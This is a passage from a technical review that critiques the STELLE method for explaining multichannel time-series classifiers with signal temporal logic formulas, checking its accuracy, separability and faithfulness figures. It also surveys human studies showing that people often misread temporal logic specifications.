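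Before ranking the formulas, STELLE multiplies each attribution by the input's value again, although the attribution already contains that value as a factor. This can reverse the formulas' order. For example, two formulas with attributions of 0.6 and 0.4 and inputs of 1 and 2 get 0.6 and 0.8. STELLE then subtracts each formula's average result for the other classes and ranks the formulas by the absolute value of the difference. In the experiments, it kept the top formulas that together made up 80% of the total.

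It then edits each selected formula using the training signals and their true labels:

1. If most signals from other classes have a higher robustness than the explained signal, put NOT in front of the formula.
2. Find the signal from another class whose robustness is next below that of the explained signal.
3. Move the threshold halfway between the two, so that the formula is true of the explained signal and false of the other.

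The thesis applies this to G[0,50](x ≥ 1.2) and a signal whose lowest value is 1.55. Suppose five signals from the other class have lowest values of 1.48, 1.58, 1.62, 1.67 and 1.71. Four of these are above 1.55, so the program negates the formula to get F[0,50](x < 1.2). It then moves the threshold to the midpoint between 1.55 and 1.58, which gives F[0,50](x < 1.565). This formula excludes four of the five signals, and another formula has to exclude the one that goes down to 1.48. The thesis gives a threshold of 1.165, which must be a mistake, because the explained signal never goes that low and would violate the formula meant to explain it.

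The program simplifies the results and joins them with AND to explain the decision. Most of the simplifications follow ordinary logical rules, such as replacing ¬¬φ with φ. But one rule, which shortens φ UNTIL[5,10] φ to φ, changes the meaning, because the long version requires φ throughout times 0 to 5 and the short version requires it only at time 0.

Other simplifications depend on the data. If pressure stays below 5 in every recording, the program deletes the condition "pressure < 5". This makes no difference on those recordings, but the shorter formula also accepts a future signal with a pressure of 6.

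A formula for a whole class is built from the explanations of all training signals whose true label is that class. An explanation distinguishes one of these signals if its robustness on that signal is outside the range for all other classes. An integer program then finds the set of explanations with the fewest nodes that together distinguish enough of the class. The program joins the chosen explanations with OR, because signals of the same class can have different patterns.

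### Accuracy on ten data sets

Ferfoglia and colleagues tested STELLE on the first ten multichannel data sets, in alphabetical order, from a public archive, skipping one with over 1,000 channels. They trained the model 30 times on each and compared its results with published results for established classifiers. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy among ten of these classifiers.

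| Data set | Classes | STELLE | Ten other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 25 | 0.95 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| AtrialFibrillation | 3 | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| BasicMotions | 4 | 0.96 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| Cricket | 12 | 0.88 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| ERing | 6 | 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.99 |
| Epilepsy | 4 | 0.94 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| EthanolConcentration | 4 | 0.32 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| HandMovementDirection | 4 | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.46 |
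| Handwriting | 26 | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.61 |
| Libras | 15 | 0.71 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| Mean | | 0.64 | 0.63 to 0.79 |

Only one of the ten other classifiers has a lower mean than STELLE, though Ferfoglia and colleagues call STELLE's performance competitive. STELLE gets its best results on the data sets where nearly every method does well. It is about as accurate as guessing on HandMovementDirection and AtrialFibrillation, although the other classifiers do little better on AtrialFibrillation. On EthanolConcentration, the best method is 50 percentage points ahead of STELLE.

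None of these competitors produces temporal logic formulas. The thesis adds eight single-channel data sets and the naval data, and its baselines there include other STL methods, such as Bombara and Belta's trees and NN-TLI. Comparing STELLE with these methods is a fairer test of what it gains or loses relative to simply learning a formula.

### The formulas it prints

The paper examines the explanations for three of the data sets, chosen because the analysis finished fastest on them. The next table gives the average number of nodes before and after simplification. For wrong decisions, it describes the formulas for the class that the network predicted.

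| Data set | Correct decision | Wrong decision | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 9.6 → 9.1 | 20.3 → 19.0 | 46.2 → 30.2 |
| ERing | 4.1 → 3.8 | 5.2 → 4.7 | 8.7 → 8.7 |
| Epilepsy | 10.4 → 9.2 | 12.0 → 9.7 | 106.0 → 101.8 |

Simplification shortens the local formulas by 5% to 19%, but its effect on the class formulas varies widely. The class formulas for Epilepsy still have more than 100 nodes on average.

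Ferfoglia and colleagues suggest that wrong decisions get longer explanations because the model is less confident about them. The evidence for this is thin, because the figures for wrong decisions on BasicMotions and Epilepsy seem to come from only three misclassified signals per data set. The averages are all multiples of one third, and the standard deviations also fit sets of three values.

ERing contains recordings of human activity in six classes. Each recording has four channels and 65 samples. One local explanation for this dataset is F[30,40](x₁ ≥ 2.156). The program standardises each channel, so the formula means that x₁ is at least 2.156 standard deviations above its mean at some moment between samples 30 and 40.

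Another local explanation is x₀ ≤ −1.9464. Ferfoglia and colleagues interpret it to mean that x₀ stays below the threshold throughout the early part of the recording. As written, though, the formula has no temporal operator, so it refers only to the first sample.

The formula for class 2 of ERing has three alternatives:

- F[12,19](x₁ ≥ 1.8418)
- F[12,19](x₁ ≥ 1.8418) ∧ G[29,38](x₂ ≤ −0.33)
- G[20,22](F[3,33](x₃ ≤ −0.0514) ∧ x₃ ≥ 1.5653)

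The middle one is redundant, because any signal that satisfies it also satisfies the first. A signal belongs to class 2 if x₁ reaches 1.84 at some point between samples 12 and 19. It also belongs if x₃ is at least 1.57 throughout samples 20 to 22 and drops to −0.05 or below at some point 3 to 33 samples after each of them.

### What separability measures

The paper scores a local explanation by its separability, the share of training signals from other classes that do not satisfy it. Every local explanation on all three data sets scores 100%.

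This result provides little information about the network. The score's definition uses the true labels, and the program has already used the same signals and labels to adjust the thresholds. Ferfoglia and colleagues also chose the settings that maximise this score, even though this made the formulas longer. The score leaves out other signals in the explained signal's class, so a formula true only of the explained signal would get 100%.

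The problem is clearest with the misclassified signals. For each one, the program generated one explanation for the class the network chose and another for the true class. Both kinds of explanation have perfect separability, so separability can't show why the network chose one class over the other.

For class formulas, separability counts the signals of the class that satisfy the formula and the signals of other classes that violate it. According to the thesis, with two classes this is the formula's accuracy, so it does not measure fidelity.

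| Data set | Network's accuracy | Global separability | Signals of the class that satisfy its formula | Other signals that violate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicMotions | 96% | 60.6% | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| ERing | 84% | 71.4% | 66.7% | 98.7% |
| Epilepsy | 94% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 93.9% |

The reported separability figures don't fit the definition, so they must have been calculated in some other way. With four classes of equal size, the last two columns for BasicMotions imply a separability of 0.25 × 50.0 + 0.75 × 97.5 ≈ 86%. Similar calculations give about 93% for ERing and 89% for Epilepsy. Formulas that are never true would score 75% with four classes and 83% with six, which is more than any of the reported values. The overall figure for Epilepsy is also lower than both the figure for correctly classified signals (72.2%) and the figure for misclassified ones (95.9%), when it should lie between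 them.

The share of signals that satisfy their own class's formula is more informative because, combined with the network's accuracy, it sets an upper limit on fidelity. On BasicMotions, the network classifies 96% of signals correctly, but only 50% satisfy the formula for their true class. So for at least 46% of signals, the network predicts the right class even though that class's formula is false. The minimum is 17% for ERing and 19% for Epilepsy. These minimums assume that accuracy and formula satisfaction were measured on the same test signals and that the classes are about equally large.

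These formulas are therefore poor as complete rules for when the network chooses a class. They work better as one-way rules, because a signal that satisfies a class's formula usually belongs to that class. This is true of 98.9% of such signals in ERing, 87.0% in BasicMotions and 80.5% in Epilepsy.

### Whether the explanations are faithful by design

Ferfoglia and colleagues call STELLE's explanations logically faithful because the model uses the formulas to make its predictions. Ferfoglia adds that methods that analyse a model only after training may not reflect its internal logic.

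The argument is partly right. Every input to the final network belongs to one formula and one class, so the network receives no other information about the signal. Integrated Gradients also measures how those inputs affect the output of the actual network, not of a simpler imitation. Changing a formula's input can change the class.

But the printed formula may have a different threshold from the formula that entered the network, and it may now begin with NOT. Neither change affects the class scores. Suppose the threshold in F[15,25](x > 2) drops to 1.5. The signal's robustness rises from 0.8 to 1.3, and the mean for class 1 rises from −0.6 to −0.1. The difference between them is still 1.4, so the score for class 0 is still 1.4/0.2 = 7. Adding NOT changes the sign of both numbers, but the score uses the absolute value of their difference, so it stays the same.

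This supports the authors' argument in one respect, because editing a formula with a single atom does not change its class scores. It also means that the threshold shown to the reader does not mark a point where those scores change. The original threshold can affect the prediction only through the kernel value, and the program sets the final threshold afterwards from the true labels. For F[30,40](x₁ ≥ 2.156), the class scores depend on the highest value of x₁ between samples 30 and 40, and the network's prediction need not change at 2.156.

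Local explanations also leave a gap because they include only selected formulas. For ERing, the network combines up to 12,000 inputs, while the average local explanation has about four nodes. The omitted formulas may determine the outcome, especially since the extra multiplication can change the ranking.

The thesis states that the class formulas do not depend on the model's predictions, and presents this as an advantage because it keeps the model's biases out of the explanation. This suits readers who want to understand the classes, but not those who want to find the network's mistakes.

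The paper reports no fidelity for either kind of explanation. For class formulas, fidelity would be easy to measure on the test signals by using the network's answers as the labels. On ERing, the network has an accuracy of 84% on 270 test signals, so its answers differ from the true labels on about 43 of them.

The thesis claims that when all the conditions in a local explanation hold, the model is likely to give the same class. This is a claim about precision, as with anchors. Testing it requires running STELLE on new signals, such as a few hundred random variants of the original signal that satisfy the formula.

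A further experiment could test the ranking by setting the inputs of the selected formulas to zero. If the ranking is right, this should change the network's answer more often than zeroing the inputs of an equal number of randomly chosen formulas. Another could test the threshold by lowering the peak of x₁ in the ERing recording step by step from 2.5 to 1.8 and noting where the network's answer changes.

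## Whether people can read and use the formulas

Even if a formula matches a classifier perfectly, it can't explain the classifier's decisions to a reader who misunderstands it. Researchers who work on STL learning rarely check whether people understand the formulas. The enumeration paper by Mohammadinejad and colleagues and the NN-TLI paper by Li and colleagues both have "interpretable" in their titles. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) lists the NN-TLI paper among six that claim human-interpretable results without any evidence from human readers.

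Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connect temporal logic with interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret the formulas. Three cited research on people to support the claim, and none tested it on anyone but its own authors. Other kinds of explanation are rarely tested on people either. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which only 128 (0.7%) included a study with people.

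### Checking formulas in a game

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults. They recruited volunteers from the general public and specialists from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Thirteen participants rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5. Everyone first received the rules of a game, an explanation of STL notation, and practice questions with feedback.

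The game was capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never move. Each question showed a starting position and an STL specification that the blue team's plans had to satisfy. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it but loses.
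- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.

Suppose a specification requires a blue agent to reach the flag by step 10 and return by step 20, but includes nothing about the red agent. Many plans that satisfy it win, but the specification is invalid because a plan can satisfy it and still lose by running into the red agent.

Each participant answered 30 questions, drawn at random from 60. The experiment compared three formats: the raw formula, English text with each condition on its own line and nested parts indented, and a decision tree like those that Bombara and colleagues' algorithm builds.

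Accuracy averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%. Participants leaned toward answering "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

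The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. Since the text replaced every symbol with words, unfamiliar notation can't be the whole problem. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The other participants were slightly more confident in their correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful.

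### Making readers work through examples

Hurley and colleagues tested whether people do better if they have to construct examples before answering. Their 55 participants came mostly from the same pool of volunteers and averaged 2 out of 5 for familiarity with formal methods. Videos, a written tutorial and practice questions introduced the game and the notation.

This time, a single blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. The experiment compared ways of working instead of formats:

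- The control group read each specification and answered.
- A second group also had to draw paths. To answer "valid", they had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost.
- A third group did the same, but a program checked each path and rejected any that violated the specification.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
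|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 min |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 min |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 min |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The two groups that drew paths spent about twice as long as the control group, but their accuracy was not significantly higher. Confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, or between right and wrong answers within a group.

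Each group had only about 15 people after excluding eight who gave up. A rough 95% interval for the benefit of drawing paths with feedback runs from −6 to +16 percentage points, so a very large benefit from one session is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

The paths help explain the mistakes. Without feedback, 34% of the paths violated the specification, although the instructions asked for paths that satisfied it. Participants who drew correct paths could still reach the wrong conclusion. On invalid specifications, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied the specification. Participants could answer "valid" after drawing three winning paths, but three winning paths don't show that every path wins.

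One participant had a better strategy: imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, it could lose only by missing the goal. This strategy is efficient because a single losing path proves a specification invalid.

Overall accuracy was 65% in this experiment and 45% in the earlier one, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The games and specifications were different, and guessing was more likely to succeed in this experiment, which offered two options instead of three. Someone who knew 30% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score 65% with two options, while knowing 18% would be enough to score 45% with three.

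### How people misread temporal operators

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied which mistakes people make with linear temporal logic. All participants had some training. The researchers surveyed 90 students on an applied logic course in 2020 and 57 in 2021, then 29 researchers who already knew the logic, and then 11 more students, who explained their reasoning aloud. The last three surveys asked participants to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

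| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English, share wrong | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula, share wrong | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Someone who receives a learned formula only has to read it, which is the easier direction. Even so, the researchers gave wrong translations for about one formula in seven. Several mistakes were common:

- Readers added or dropped an ALWAYS, for example by taking "x holds now" to mean "x always holds".
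- They applied a condition at the wrong time, such as one step too late.
- They thought that "p UNTIL q" could be true even if q never happened.
- They assumed that EVENTUALLY refers to the first moment when part of its condition is true.

Researchers in the field can misread their own formulas. Ferfoglia and colleagues, for example, read x₀ ≤ −1.9464 as if it contained an ALWAYS operator.

The mistake about EVENTUALLY is hard to notice because ordinary English encourages it. For example, it is natural to read the earlier formula for a heated room, F[0,10](T ≥ 25 ∧ G[0,60](T ≥ 22)), as "the room reaches 25 degrees within ten minutes and then stays at 22 or above for an hour". Suppose the room reaches 25 degrees at minute 3, cools to 21 at minute 5, reaches 25 again at minute 8, and then stays above 22 until minute 70. The formula is true because minute 8 satisfies both conditions, but the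 English sentence can seem false because the room cooled below 22 after first reaching 25.

The formula is true for this recording because EVENTUALLY requires only one suitable starting moment in the first ten minutes. Minute 8 is suitable, since the room is at 25 degrees and stays above 22 for the next hour. A reader who checks only the hour starting at minute 3 finds 21 degrees at minute 5 and wrongly concludes that the formula is false. If a classifier's answers matched the formula, this reader would mispredict its answer for the recording.

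Participants in the study made this mistake when they had to write a formula for a red light being on in exactly one step. Some wrote a formula meaning "eventually, red is on and is off from the next step onwards". A light that goes on, off, on, and then stays off satisfies this formula, although it was on twice. Twelve students in 2021 and three in 2022 made this mistake, as did some of the researchers.

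### Translating formulas into plain language

Siu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether translating formulas into English helps, because their participants saw specifications both as formulas and as English text. Participants had a higher opinion of the English text, but it did not measurably improve their accuracy.

Results from other tasks are more favourable. In an experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues found that people wrote more correct specifications with ready-made patterns than with linear temporal logic. *ASQ-IT* is an interface for building temporal logic queries about a trained agent's behaviour. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people with no training in logic could identify relevant queries and understand the results, although some had trouble with constraints. In both studies, people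 used a given structure to express what they wanted to say or ask, rather than interpreting a finished formula.

Plain language can also be ambiguous where the formula is not. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues discuss sentences with an exact formal meaning, such as "if R holds, then S holds after 1 time unit". A reader might wonder whether S has to hold only at that moment or from then on. The English sentence about the heated room has a similar problem. An accurate version is hardly easier to read than the formula: "at some moment in the first ten minutes, not necessarily the first time the room reaches 25 degrees, the temperature is at least 25 and stays at 22 or above for the next hour".

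Large language models can now produce such translations. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) uses them to help people write STL requirements without seeing any formulas. A model turns the user's requirement into a formula, and the system translates the formula back into English. The user then accepts the result or explains what is wrong, for up to ten rounds.

In one example, a projector room's blind had to remain closed for the next five minutes. The model produced F[0,300](blind closed), where F means EVENTUALLY. The English version read that the blind is closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds", which made the error clear. After a correction in English, the model replaced EVENTUALLY with ALWAYS.

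Ye and Yin tested the system with users on 40 requirements and seven language models, which gave 280 sessions. Users accepted a formula in 202 of them (72%). The acceptance rate was 96% with the four strongest models and 40% with the three weakest.

These figures measure acceptance, not understanding. Ye and Yin point out that acceptance does not prove that the formula matches what the user meant. Every session used the English version, so the results can't show whether people would have done worse with formulas. The users could also spot a mismatch more easily because they knew what they wanted, whereas someone reading a formula learned from a classifier has no intention of their own to compare it with.

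In a separate check of 634 formulas that the full system accepted, experts judged 629 (99.2%) correct. In the large-scale tests, however, a language model decided which formulas to accept. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) also uses a language model to compare a formula's English translation with the original instruction. Such checks can catch translation errors, but they don't measure what a human reader understands.

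### Showing examples with the formula

After their experiments with the games, both research teams recommended showing people example behaviours. Siu and colleagues suggest presenting examples alongside the specification, and asking people which of several specifications is valid, to counter the tendency to answer "valid". Hurley and colleagues suggest generating varied examples that satisfy the formula with very low robustness, since these may be edge cases a reader would overlook.

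Software can already generate example signals that satisfy a given formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes one such tool, STL Debugger. Even with a background in logic, the researchers found it useful for correcting their own formulas for traffic scenarios.

Example signals with low robustness lie close to a threshold, so they help readers understand the numbers in a formula, but they may not expose a misunderstanding of its structure. In the heated-room example, a room that reaches 27 degrees on its second rise and then never drops below 24 satisfies the formula with a robustness of at least 2. A search for low-robustness signals would miss this recording, even though recordings like it correct the misreading.

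### From game rules to classifiers

None of these experiments had people use a formula to predict or check a classifier's answers. How well the results apply here depends on what the reader wants to do.

Predicting the answer for one signal is easier than judging a game specification, because the reader only has to check whether that signal satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues asked questions of this type. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found a higher success rate than in their own experiment, even though their own participants had more training and only two options to choose from.

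Deciding whether a classifier is safe to use is closer to the games, because the reader has to consider all the signals that satisfy the formula and look for one that should have been classified differently. The tendency to approve specifications would be a serious problem here. For example, the gearbox formula from Mohammadinejad and colleagues allows full throttle at the start, but only a reader looking for a bad drive is likely to notice, because the formula seems sensible to anyone who imagines a gentle one.

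Readers may do better with learned formulas that have only one or two primitives than volunteers did with the game specifications, which were often longer. Neither experiment found a significant effect of length or nesting, but they didn't test formulas that short. Engineers who know what the channels measure may also do better than volunteers facing an unfamiliar game. But Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and colleagues in which computer scientists reasoned less logically about specifications that referred to real-world things.

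The game specifications are exact rules for the agent's plans, but a learned formula may match the classifier only some of the time or in only one direction. A reader could therefore understand every symbol in an anchor, for example, and still mistake it for a complete rule.
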